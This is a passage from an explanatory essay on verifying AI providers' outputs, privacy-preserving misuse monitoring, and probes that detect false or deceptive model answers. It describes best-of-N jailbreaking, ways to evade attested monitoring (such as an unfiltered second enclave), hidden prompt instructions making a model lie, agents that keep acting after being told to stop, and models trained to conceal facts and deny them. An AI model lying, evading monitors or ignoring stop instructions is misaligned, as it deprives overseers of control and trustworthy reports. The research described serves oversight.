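Karvonen and colleagues address this with a method called Token-DiFR. A model gives every possible next token a score. Common serving software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always generates the same sequence. A verifier who knows the seed can reproduce the random numbers exactly, so her totals should differ from the provider's only by rounding errors.

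For each token, she calculates

gap = highest total − total of the token the provider reported.

Suppose the model gives "500" a score of 6.0 and "250" a score of 5.2, and the seed adds 0.3 to the first and 0.9 to the second. "500" wins by 6.3 to 6.1. On her own GPU, the verifier might get 6.29 and 6.11. She would still pick "500", so the gap would be zero. If the totals had been almost equal, she might have picked "250", but the gap would be tiny. If the provider reported "750", with a total of only 3.5, the gap would be about 2.8, far more than rounding could cause.

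The verifier limits the effect of extreme values, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on several kinds of hardware. In the researchers' tests, more than 98 percent of the tokens matched exactly. With about 300 tokens, the verifier could almost perfectly detect parameters compressed to four bits. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory less precisely, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A reply about a drug dose might have 100 tokens, so this method is better for judging a provider's whole service than a single short answer.

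Token-DiFR adds no work for the provider, and checking an answer takes less computation than generating it because a model can process a finished text in one pass. But the verifier needs the model's parameters, the full prompt and the seed. For an open model, anyone with a suitable GPU can do without the seed by asking the service to always pick the most likely token. For a closed model such as Gemini, only the company and those it trusts have the parameters.

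Providers can also use the method to check their own machines. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its software from choosing the most likely tokens. Some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The provider records the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer, with their positions, and encodes them as a polynomial to make a short fingerprint. The verifier runs the same text through her own copy of the model and checks that the activations nearly match. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC's fixed threshold misses small changes such as quantisation. Their version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations differently and can detect four-bit parameters from as few as two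 tokens.

However, activation fingerprints have a serious gap, because they can show that the right model processed a text but not that it wrote the text. An employee could type "take 5,000 milligrams twice a day", run it through the genuine model and record a perfect fingerprint. Token-DiFR would probably detect this if the message were long enough, because the model would rarely have generated those words with that seed.

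### Cryptographic proofs

A provider can also prove which parameters it used without revealing them. It first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the parameters and a secret random number. Outsiders cannot work out the parameters from the string, and the provider cannot later find different parameters that fit it. For each answer, the provider generates a proof that the committed parameters turn the user's prompt into that answer. The user's software checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. The proof is called zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else about the parameters.

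Many of these systems keep the proof short by encoding the steps of the computation as a polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. Suppose a dishonest provider encodes a false computation as a polynomial of degree one million, and the verifier tests one point chosen at random from 10¹⁸. The false polynomial passes with probability at most 10⁶ / 10¹⁸, or one in a trillion. The provider must commit to the polynomial before it learns which point the verifier will test.

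Checking such a proof is quick, but producing one takes a lot of computation. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 986 seconds to commit to a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. They also repeat an estimate that proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days. That is probably too pessimistic because it assumes a separate proof for every token, and the model can process a finished answer in one pass. Even so, the 13 minutes zkLLM took to prove one pass is too long to wait in a chat.

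Most of these systems also prove the computation of a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers, because ordinary GPU arithmetic is hard to prove. The simplified version sometimes picks a different token from the one the user received, and then even an honest provider has no valid proof.

Proving only part of the computation takes much less computation than proving all of it. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) imagine a hospital without a GPU that sends a patient's record to a medical model run by a cloud provider. The provider commits to all the model's activations, and the hospital checks a selection from the layers that matter most to the output. For Llama 2, the researchers report that this added 0.97 percent to the provider's time, and that the hospital's check would take 0.12 percent as long as generating the answer. The method needs a trusted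 party to carry out a one-time setup, and tampering outside the selected layers may go unnoticed.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a provider should prove only a small random sample of its answers. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. For every request, the provider's software commits to the scores it gave the possible next tokens, which slows the service by about 1 percent. The auditor then reveals which requests were hers, and the provider has to prove how far its scores for them were from those the committed model would give at full precision. Rounding causes small, predictable differences, while quantisation or substituting another model causes larger ones.

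The number of requests the auditor needs depends on how often the provider cheats. Let α be the share of requests on which it cheats, *d* the chance that a proof exposes the cheating on one such request, and η the acceptable risk of missing it altogether. The auditor needs

N = log η / log(1 − α*d*)

requests. If the provider cheats on 10 percent of requests, a proof exposes only 1 percent of those, and the auditor accepts a 5 percent risk, N is about 3,000. This is the rule of three again, since 3 / 0.001 = 3,000. A busy service would barely notice 3,000 proofs among the billions of requests it may handle each day.

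Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cannot recognise the auditor and that it cheats on at least 10 percent of requests, because a company that wants to save money gains little from cheating less often. Both assumptions are plausible for a company that cuts costs, but a company that altered its answers to one particular person would almost certainly pass the audit.

Song, an independent researcher, claimed in *FlashProve-Next* (November 2026) to prove individual answers without changing how the provider runs its model. Software records the computation while the model answers, and another program later proves a random sample of the steps. The system lets each step differ from the exact result by as much as rounding could explain, so it doesn't need a simplified model.

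Song reports that, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, one proof took about seven and a half minutes to generate on a GPU and was about 8 megabytes. An ordinary processor checked a proof of that size in about 10 milliseconds. These are the developer's own measurements, on a model far smaller than those behind popular chatbots. Song also says that the argument that this version of the system keeps the parameters secret has an unfinished step.

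The system checks only a sample of the computation, so it can miss some cheating. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half the computation or replace almost half the tokens and still pass. Song considers this acceptable because the usual ways of saving money, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, affect nearly all of the computation. Lowering that limit from 50 to 10 percent would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and each proof would take about 6.6 times as much work.

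### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid FlashProve-Next proof shows that the provider has a record of a computation that leads to the answer. It does not show which machine did the computation or when, so the provider could have sent the answer first and done the computation afterwards. Song argues that this would save no money, because producing the record later costs at least as much as running the model honestly.

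This reasoning covers providers that want to save computing power, but someone may have other reasons to interfere. Changing "500" to "5,000" in a 200-word answer would alter only a token or two, far below any limit Song considers. Song explicitly excludes small output changes from the system's guarantees. For the patient, one altered number could do more harm than a switch to a weaker model that happened to give the right dose.

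*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that the commitment also has a weakness. A valid proof ties an answer to the parameters the provider committed to, even if those parameters are worth much less than the provider claims.

A valid proof, like an attestation, can accompany a false answer. Even Google's own version of Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 16 percent of the medical exam questions wrong.

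### When the verifier cannot see the prompt

Zhou and colleagues compared 50 defences for AI services and found that customers cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without the provider's cooperation. Tests run by outsiders don't need that cooperation, and the testers write their own prompts, so the tests work just as well when other people's conversations cannot be observed.

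The table compares what each method would need from the user who asked about her drug and what it could show about the answer of 500 milligrams.

| Method | Does the verifier need her prompt? | What else does the verifier need? | What could it show about her answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing or one-word fingerprints | No | A trusted copy of the model, or earlier answers from it | The service usually runs the expected model |
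| IMMACULATE | No | The provider's commitments and proofs | The provider is unlikely to cheat on a large share of requests |
| Token-DiFR | Yes | The parameters and the seed | The model would have picked these words, if the text is long enough |
| TOPLOC | Yes | The parameters and the recorded activations | The model has processed this text |
| A proof for each answer | Yes, but her own phone could check it | The provider's commitment and proof | The committed parameters lead to this answer, within the permitted error |

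An auditor testing Incognito Chat, the mode in which she asked her question, can ask for random numbers like any other user. The relay that hides users' identities from Meta would hide his too, so Meta would find it hard to treat his requests differently. But nobody outside Meta has a trusted copy of Muse Spark to compare the answers with. He could compare this month's answers with last month's and detect that the model had changed, but he couldn't establish that it was Muse Spark in either month.

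The enclave's attestation, and the public log of model fingerprints behind it, could show that the same model was running on the day she asked and the day he ran his tests. His findings would then apply to the model that answered her. He could skip the random numbers and ask several thousand questions about drug doses, which would give her a much better idea of whether to believe the answer.

Recomputing her own answer would be harder. Only Meta has Muse Spark's parameters, so she would have to show Meta the conversation she wanted to keep private. Meta could run the verifier in a second enclave so that no employee saw the text, but then she would be trusting one enclave to check another. If she had used an open model on her laptop and saved the prompt, settings and seed, she could repeat the run without showing anyone the conversation.

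A cryptographic proof would let her check the conversation and still keep it private, because her phone already has the prompt and the answer. Incognito Chat doesn't offer such proofs, and if it did, the enclave would have to keep a record of the computation until the proof was ready. Meta now promises to discard the question and answer as soon as it has replied. Her doctor could check the proof too, but she would have to show him everything she had typed unless somebody designed a proof that hid part of the prompt.

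## Can automated checks run where people cannot look?

Software can read a conversation that people cannot. A provider can place a classifier inside the closed channel, next to the model, where it receives the prompt and the answer as plaintext. The classifier typically scores how likely each text is to be harmful, and the provider chooses a threshold above which the software acts. A lower threshold catches more harmful conversations but also interrupts more harmless ones.

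The software can handle the problem inside the channel, for example by blocking the answer or showing the user a helpline number. Or it can send out a safety signal, a short report with details such as the problem's category and severity, while the text stays in the channel.

A user might ask a chatbot what dose of her drug would be fatal. She may be suicidal, a nurse, or a parent wondering whether to lock the medicine cabinet. Nobody outside learns that she asked if the classifier only blocks the answer, but if it reports "self-harm, high severity" with her account name, the provider learns something very private without reading her chat. A signal with ten categories and three levels of severity has only 30 possible values, but one of them can reveal the most sensitive fact in the conversation.

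### Meta keeps the verdicts inside

Incognito Chat handles everything inside the enclave. Christakis and Swire describe two layers of protection. Meta trains the model to refuse certain requests, and separate classifiers can force a refusal when the model would have replied. For suicide and self-harm, companies generally train their models to direct people to expert help instead of refusing. Christakis and Swire name two of the classifiers: Llama Guard 2, which looks for harmful content, and Llama Code Shield, which looks for insecure code. The names come from a Meta page about the older Llama 3 models, so Incognito Chat may use different ones.

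The enclave encrypts a refusal like any other answer. But if a classifier sent more data for "harmful" than for "harmless" to the software that coordinates the models, an engineer could work out the verdict from the size of the encrypted traffic. Meta says it designed the system so that the company cannot observe that size.

A verdict could also escape through error logs. The enclave exports only log messages that match a list of approved patterns, and the attestation covers this list. Meta also exports numerical counters from the enclave without further filtering, because it considers them free of user data. Whether that is true depends on what they count and how often Meta reads them. A daily total of blocked answers would reveal nothing about any one person, but seeing the count rise by one while only one request was running would reveal that request's verdict. Meta says the teams responsible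 review every counter they export.

This secrecy leaves Meta with little evidence about how well its safeguards work. Meta sets the threshold but cannot see the refusals that result. If an update made the classifier block every question about overdoses, including the nurse's, Meta would find out only from complaints or its own tests. The Decoder pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg did not explain how Meta would detect misuse when he presented Incognito Chat.

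### Why providers want to compare requests

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that a system which checks each request separately will miss some of the most serious misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works. Even if the safeguards stop 99 percent of the variations, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The classifier labels the successful prompt harmless, but 300 nearly identical prompts from one account are easy to recognise.

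Comparing requests can also make up for a weak classifier. A rule might flag an account if the classifier has flagged at least three of the account's last 20 requests. If an attacker disguises his requests so well that each has only a 30 percent chance of being flagged, he still has a 96 percent chance of triggering the rule. An ordinary customer whose requests each have a 1 percent chance of being wrongly flagged has about a 0.1 percent chance of triggering it.

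This calculation assumes that false flags occur at random, which is too optimistic. A security firm that tests its clients' defences spends all day sending requests that look like attacks, so a system that adds up the firm's flags will give it a higher suspicion score than one that assesses each request separately. In the Chinese spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the attackers pretended to be such a firm.

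Software can compare requests only if someone has stored them, which is why Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and applies on every platform that offers Anthropic's most capable class of models, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. It affected businesses that had zero data retention, but not consumers, whose chats Anthropic already kept.

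By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, the automated systems have flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system that it says can find patterns across requests while preserving zero data retention. Its reasons for wanting to look at more than one interaction were similar to Anthropic's. Attackers may probe the safeguards repeatedly, coordinate several accounts or disguise a threat as routine research, and an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may keep acting after its user has told it to stop. But OpenAI argued that a requirement to let the provider keep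 sensitive content conflicts with many customers' security obligations.

For the pharmacy chain from the earlier example, Private Safety Processing would work roughly like this:

1. A user asks the pharmacy's assistant a question, and OpenAI's model answers it.
2. The pharmacy stores the conversation on infrastructure it controls. In a second version, OpenAI stores the conversation in encrypted form, and the pharmacy controls the keys. OpenAI's staff have no copy of them.
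3. OpenAI's automated systems examine the conversation together with related ones.
4. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but none of the text. The pharmacy receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to take action against the account.
6. The pharmacy can investigate in its own records. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to send OpenAI the relevant parts of the conversation.

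The announcement does not explain how, in the third step, the system decides that two interactions are related, or where the software runs when it reads the decrypted text. OpenAI promises that its employees cannot read the conversations, although its programs can. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders could not check this promise until OpenAI published the technical white paper it had planned for September.

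OpenAI's developer documentation now refers to that white paper and describes three arrangements. In November 2026, OpenAI listed them as follows:

- **Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing:** the customer has to set up its own storage and meet further technical requirements.
- **Private Retention with Private Safety Processing**, formerly called Eyes Off: OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. Nobody at OpenAI reviews it unless the law requires them to.
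- **Safety Retention:** OpenAI may store content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it.

In its August announcement, OpenAI said that its staff would not see customer content even when the system flagged it. But OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer and substitute Private Retention or, for severe risks, Safety Retention, so a customer who relied on that assurance could later be notified that people may read its flagged conversations. OpenAI also said that customers would control the keys to anything stored with it, but its documentation on Private Retention mentions only encrypted logs and refers readers to an appendix of the white paper.

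According to the documentation, under Private Retention OpenAI may keep not only flagged requests but also a sample of requests for automated review. The sample is useful for measuring the classifier because the flagged requests don't include those it missed. But if only software reviews the sample, the resulting estimate can be no more reliable than that software.

According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, OpenAI offers Private Safety Processing only to eligible API and enterprise customers, and consumer ChatGPT plans do not get zero data retention either.

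### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic then announced a similar system. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that companies generally understood why Anthropic wanted to retain data, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models on those terms. Anthropic worked on an alternative with more than 100 customers, including a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

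Under the new system, a business can keep its records in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen customer login details. It sends any flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them. The storage, the keys and the fully automated review are separate options. Anthropic charges nothing for them, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer.

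Anthropic still thinks human reviewers are useful because they can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but its customers wanted their own employees to do the reviewing. Many of these customers work under rules about who may see legal advice, unpublished financial information or drug safety reports, and their staff already have the necessary training and clearance. This arrangement makes sense for a pharmacy chain, whose pharmacists would also be much better than Anthropic's reviewers at telling whether a question about a fatal dose came from a colleague or from someone planning a poisoning.

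Sending flags to the customer works less well if the customer is the one misusing the model, since a company using it to attack others would be warned about its own behaviour. Anthropic's announcement does not cover what happens if a customer ignores a flag, or whether Anthropic receives a copy. OpenAI at least receives a category and severity that it can act on.

Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in autumn 2026 and, until then, gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It had argued that effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful period, so it apparently accepted some additional risk to keep these customers. On the launch page, *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promises "complete privacy" under the new system. That is true only if privacy means that no Anthropic employee reads the text, since the company's software does read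 it.

The table compares the arrangements, with all three options switched on for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

| Arrangement | Where the conversation is kept | Who may read it after a flag | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Incognito Chat | Nowhere on Meta's servers after the reply | Only the user, unless she reports it | Nothing |
| OpenAI: zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage | The customer's staff | Category and severity |
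| OpenAI: Private Retention | OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted | The customer's staff in their own records; OpenAI's staff only if the law requires it | Category and severity |
| OpenAI: Safety Retention | OpenAI's infrastructure, if flagged | OpenAI's reviewers | The flagged text |
| Anthropic: 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud platform | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The flagged text |
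| Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account | The customer's staff | Not stated; flags go to the customer |

### Ten thousand flags and nobody to read them

Human review matters because serious misuse is rare, and when a classifier looks for something rare, most of its flags are false. Take one million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It produces

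0.90 × 100 = 90 correct flags, and

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false flags.

That makes 10,089 flags, of which only 0.9 percent are correct. The classifier also misses ten harmful conversations.

This is a good result if people can read the flagged text. At two minutes per flag, one reviewer could read them all in about 336 hours, or a little over eight working weeks. The classifier has cut a million conversations down to a number a small team can read, and the team can clear most of the 9,999 harmless ones before the flags have consequences for anyone.

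If nobody may read the text, the provider has to act on the flag alone. Blocking a single answer is usually acceptable, since a nurse whose question triggers a false alarm can rephrase it or look elsewhere. Closing accounts is much harder to justify, because if each conversation came from a different person, the provider would ban 111 innocent people for every guilty one. Referring all 10,089 people to the police would be even worse.

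The provider could raise the threshold. Suppose the stricter setting catches only half of the harmful conversations but wrongly flags just one harmless conversation in 10,000. It would then produce 50 correct flags and about 100 false ones. A third of the flags would be right, but 50 harmful conversations would go unnoticed instead of ten.

A second classifier could check the first one's flags. If it confirms 90 percent of the correct flags and only 1 percent of the false ones, 81 correct flags and about 100 false ones remain, so about 45 percent of the remaining flags are right. But this assumes that the two classifiers make different mistakes, and Goldman's warning about second opinions applies here. If the second classifier was trained on similar data and confirms half of the false flags, about 5,000 false ones remain and fewer than 2 percent of the remaining flags are right.

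OpenAI and Anthropic both give the flags to the customers' own staff. If the million conversations came from 500 equally large customers, each would receive about 20 flags, and most customers would receive only false ones. Their security teams might then stop reading the flags carefully.

The provider would also have trouble confirming that the classifier catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 1 percent, since test conversations may not resemble real ones. Appeals reveal some of the false flags but almost nothing about the harmful conversations the classifier missed, because people only appeal when they have been flagged.

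### Proving that a check ran

Users of these systems mostly have to take the company's word that it runs the checks it describes. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) propose a way for users to verify this. A guardrail is a program that checks what goes into and comes out of an AI agent. Someone who runs an agent as a bot on a messaging service might advertise a well-known guardrail but skip it, and the bot's users would have no way to tell.

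The researchers use an enclave's attestation to close this gap:

1. The developer puts the guardrail inside a public wrapper program that handles all of the agent's inputs, tool use and answers.
2. The enclave loads the wrapper and computes its fingerprint, *m*. Only then does the developer load the agent itself, whose instructions can stay secret.
3. The user sends a question, *x*, and the agent produces a response, *r*, which the guardrail checks.
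4. The enclave signs an attestation that contains *m* and a second fingerprint, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), computed from the question and the response.
5. The user computes both fingerprints herself, from the public code and the text on her screen, and compares them with the signed ones.

If the developer had changed the guardrail, *m* would not match, and if he had changed the answer afterwards, *d* would not match. The researchers changed the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the response 100 times, and verification caught every change. This shows that the software works against simple tampering, but the researchers did not attack the enclave itself.

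The enclave made the guardrails and the agent 25 to 38 percent slower. Each attestation took about a tenth of a second to create and five thousandths of a second to check. The server cost only 19 cents an hour, though this was 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one, mainly because the enclave needs more memory.

In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, a user asks whether to put all of her $20,000 in savings into a newly launched crypto token. The bot says no and provides an attestation. In this version, the second fingerprint covers only the response, so somebody could show the same attested "no" beside a different question and the attestation would still be valid. Similarly, a doctor who received an attested "500 milligrams, twice a day" couldn't tell what the patient had asked.

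A valid proof is also weak evidence that the answer is safe, because the guardrail may be inaccurate. The researchers tested Llama Guard 3 on a set of messages, a little under a quarter of which were unsafe, judging by their figures. It caught 54 percent of the unsafe messages and wrongly flagged 11 percent of the safe ones. At the same rates, it would catch 54 of the 100 harmful conversations in the previous example and wrongly flag about 110,000 others. Only about one flag in 2,000 would be correct, compared with 59 percent in the test, because harmful conversations are much rarer in the example.

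Users need the guardrail's code to be published so they can verify the proof, but a dishonest developer can use the same code to test misleading financial advice until he finds some that the guardrail accepts. A bug in the wrapper could also let the agent bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only written instructions afterwards, because these cannot run as code. They warn against advertising their system as a proof of safety.

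Their version also doesn't create a closed channel. It assumes that the developer may see the conversation, and in the experiments the wrapper sent text to outside services that ran the agent's model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard 3. To offer such proofs for Incognito Chat, Meta would have to keep the model and the classifiers in enclaves, as it does now, and also publish the classifiers or let someone test them. An outside auditor could test a secret classifier and publish the results with the classifier's fingerprint. The user's phone could then confirm that the same classifier had checked her answer, and attackers would not get a copy to practise on.

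### Regulating the process instead of collecting chats

The same approach could help a regulator prevent misuse without reading everyone's conversations. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) proposes requiring every request to pass through access controls, safety filters and an audit log inside an enclave. She wrote the essay during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of superhuman AI, but the views are her own.

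An auditor would connect to the service much as a user's phone does and request an attestation. After reviewing the code, he could confirm that the running version contains the required filters without seeing anyone's chats. A zero-knowledge proof from an outside company could show that a user was old enough to use the service without revealing who she was. If a filter flagged a conversation, the software would pass it to another private AI system, which would decide what to do under its own rules.

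This second system would replace the human reviewers in the base-rate example. It could read all 10,089 flagged conversations in full, spend more time on each than the first classifier did, and might clear many of the false alarms. But it could still make the same kinds of mistakes as the first classifier, and no one could read the conversations to check.

The auditor would also need to confirm that the filters run. As Gloria Z notes, a program can be present in an enclave without being used, so the code has to force every request through the filters. A more serious gap is that an attestation covers only one enclave. The operator could start a second one on the same machine, with a different model and no filters, and neither enclave could detect the other.

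The second enclave poses little threat to the user with the drug question, because her phone can refuse to connect to software that lacks the required checks. A regulator needs stronger evidence, since a person who wants dangerous help would willingly connect to the unfiltered machine. Gloria Z worries most about a state that secretly trains a powerful model. If a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the operator hides 1 percent of them, those 100 GPUs would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty MIRI has proposed. She suggests auditors could look for hidden computing by measuring a data centre's electricity use and repeating randomly chosen computations.

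### Checking for truth as well as harm

An automated check inside a closed channel could also look for false answers. The systems that OpenAI and Anthropic describe look for misuse, stolen accounts and agents that exceed their instructions, but not for false answers. Jin and colleagues, however, ran both Llama Guard and a factuality guardrail. The factuality guardrail uses Loki, an open-source program that picks out the factual claims in an answer, searches the web for evidence and judges whether each claim is supported.

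On a set of knowledge questions, Loki flagged 81 percent of the false answers, but also 39 percent of the true ones. Suppose it did equally well on 1,000 answers about drugs, 50 of which were wrong. It would flag about 40 of the wrong answers and 370 of the right ones. Of the roughly 590 answers it passed, about 1.6 percent would be wrong, compared with 5 percent before the check.

So many false alarms would annoy users, but a tenth of the flags would be correct. The classifier in the harm example is much more accurate, yet fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be correct, because dangerous conversations are far rarer than false answers.

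A truth check can also show its flags to the user. Someone asking whether 500 milligrams is the right dose wants to know about any doubt and can ask her pharmacist. The enclave can put the warning next to the answer without anyone at the company seeing either. A warning shown only to the user is of limited use in a harm check, because she may be the person the provider wants to stop.

Loki itself would be awkward to use in a private chat. It took about 20 seconds to check an answer that the agent had written in 2.5 seconds. It also sends search queries to the open web, and a query about the maximum dose of a particular drug reveals much of what the user asked, even if the search company doesn't know who the user is.

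For medicines, the provider could avoid the search by storing the official prescribing information inside the enclave. The software would look up the drug and compare the dose with the permitted range, which should take a fraction of a second. It would catch an answer of 5,000 milligrams. Like a human reviewer, it would miss a dose that was too high only for this patient, unless she mentioned her kidneys or the software prompted her to.

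## Can a model's internal states show whether its answer is false?

A stored list of permitted doses helps only with questions about medicines. A more general check could use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (its internal numbers) instead of the text. The probe can run in the enclave next to the model, score each answer and release only the score. Unlike the factuality guardrail Loki, it needs no web search, and it needs very little extra computing because the model already produces the activations.

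A score indicating that an answer is probably false would reveal less about the user than the label "self-harm, high severity", because models give wrong answers on every subject. But it is hard to work out what the score measures.

### How a probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand of them. This list is the activation vector, *h*. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

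*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the vector had only two numbers, *h* = (2, −1), with weights *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1. The total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the score would be about 0.82.

To train the probe, researchers run the model on statements or answers they have labelled true or false and record the activations at one layer. A standard fitting method then adjusts *w* and *b*, leaving the model unchanged, until the false answers score high and the true ones score low. A simpler method subtracts the average activation vector of the true answers from that of the false answers and uses the difference as *w*.

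A probe also needs a threshold. One common way to set it is to pick the score that only 1 percent of ordinary answers exceed. Many studies avoid this choice by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score false answers lower than true ones.

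### Early evidence that models represent truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied Meta's Llama 2 models using simple true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. When they reduced the models' activations to two dimensions, the true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish words as true or false with more than 95 percent accuracy.

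These probes might have been detecting likely text instead of true text, because true statements are usually more probable than false ones. In negated sentences, however, the likely text can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance on sentences of this kind, so likelihood alone could not explain the results.

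Marks and Tegmark also edited the activations while the model classified statements as true or false. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding their best probe's direction to the activations of false statements moved the model's output 85 percent of the way to its usual output for true ones. Subtracting the direction from the activations of true statements moved the output 97 percent of the way to its usual output for false ones. The model therefore seems to use the information the probe detects when it classifies a statement.

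They tested only simple, uncontroversial statements, and say they could not distinguish truth from closely related properties such as "commonly believed". That distinction matters a great deal to someone asking about a dose if the common belief is wrong.

Later studies found that the representation varies across layers and types of truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on some early layers were nearly perfect on plain statements but got almost every negated statement backwards, while probes on middle layers handled both. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which tested Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but probes trained on flattering falsehoods did not carry over to those five types. The gap was wider in chat models than in the same models before chat training.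 A provider that wanted to detect flattery inside a closed channel would probably have to train a probe on examples of flattery.

### Lies, guesses and confident mistakes

Suppose the chatbot answers "500 milligrams, twice a day" when the right dose is 250. It could have produced this error in three ways:

- A lie: the model represents 250 as correct but writes 500, perhaps because a supplement seller's hidden instructions tell it to recommend more.
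- A guess: the drug is rare, the model has no settled representation of the dose, and it writes a number that fits the sentence.
- A confident mistake: the model learned the wrong dose from its training text and represents 500 as correct.

If a model is lying, a probe may find a representation in its activations that contradicts the answer. If it is guessing, a probe may find signs that it isn't recalling anything. But if it is confidently mistaken, its activations agree with the answer, and the evidence of the error is in a source the probe cannot read, such as a drug's leaflet.

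### Detecting lies

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published one of the best-known lie probes in 2025. They trained it on true facts, presenting each one once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The probe scores each token in a new answer, then averages those scores. They reported that it caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers at a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of ordinary ones.

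In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute and found an apparent error in how the published code set the threshold. The code pooled the scores of individual tokens from all the ordinary answers, when it should have averaged the scores within each answer first. With the threshold corrected, the same probe caught 73.2 percent of deceptive answers in a set of role-playing scenarios, down from 96 percent.

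Cooney and colleagues then tested the probe on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They asked trivia questions that each model could answer correctly, and used 64 prompts to make it lie and 64 to make it answer honestly. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. The median was 84 percent, and the probe generally did better on more capable models.

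The probe did much worse when the lying came from training instead of an instruction. The researchers trained 13 models to hide something. Some hid that they treated every user as female. When a user asked one of these models to translate into French a sentence about her trip to a bakery, it used feminine verb forms, but when she asked directly, it denied having any information about her gender. On the 13 models, the probe's median balanced accuracy was 52 percent, where chance would give 50 percent. A new probe, which reads the activations while the model answers "did you lie?", reached 65 percent. The researchers conclude that lie detectors cannot yet support confident claims about what a model believes, although they may still be useful alongside other tools in an audit.

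Even these figures depend on knowing which answers are lies. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might represent it as green or might repeat the phrase automatically, and in neither case would it be lying. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently can't test a detector properly because they lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

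A probe can also score well by detecting something other than falsehood. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models, including Google's Gemma 4, play characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 true and false answers. On Llama 3.3, most of the earlier probes they tested separated true answers from false ones well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and no true answer did, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same instruction, the AUROC of the "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

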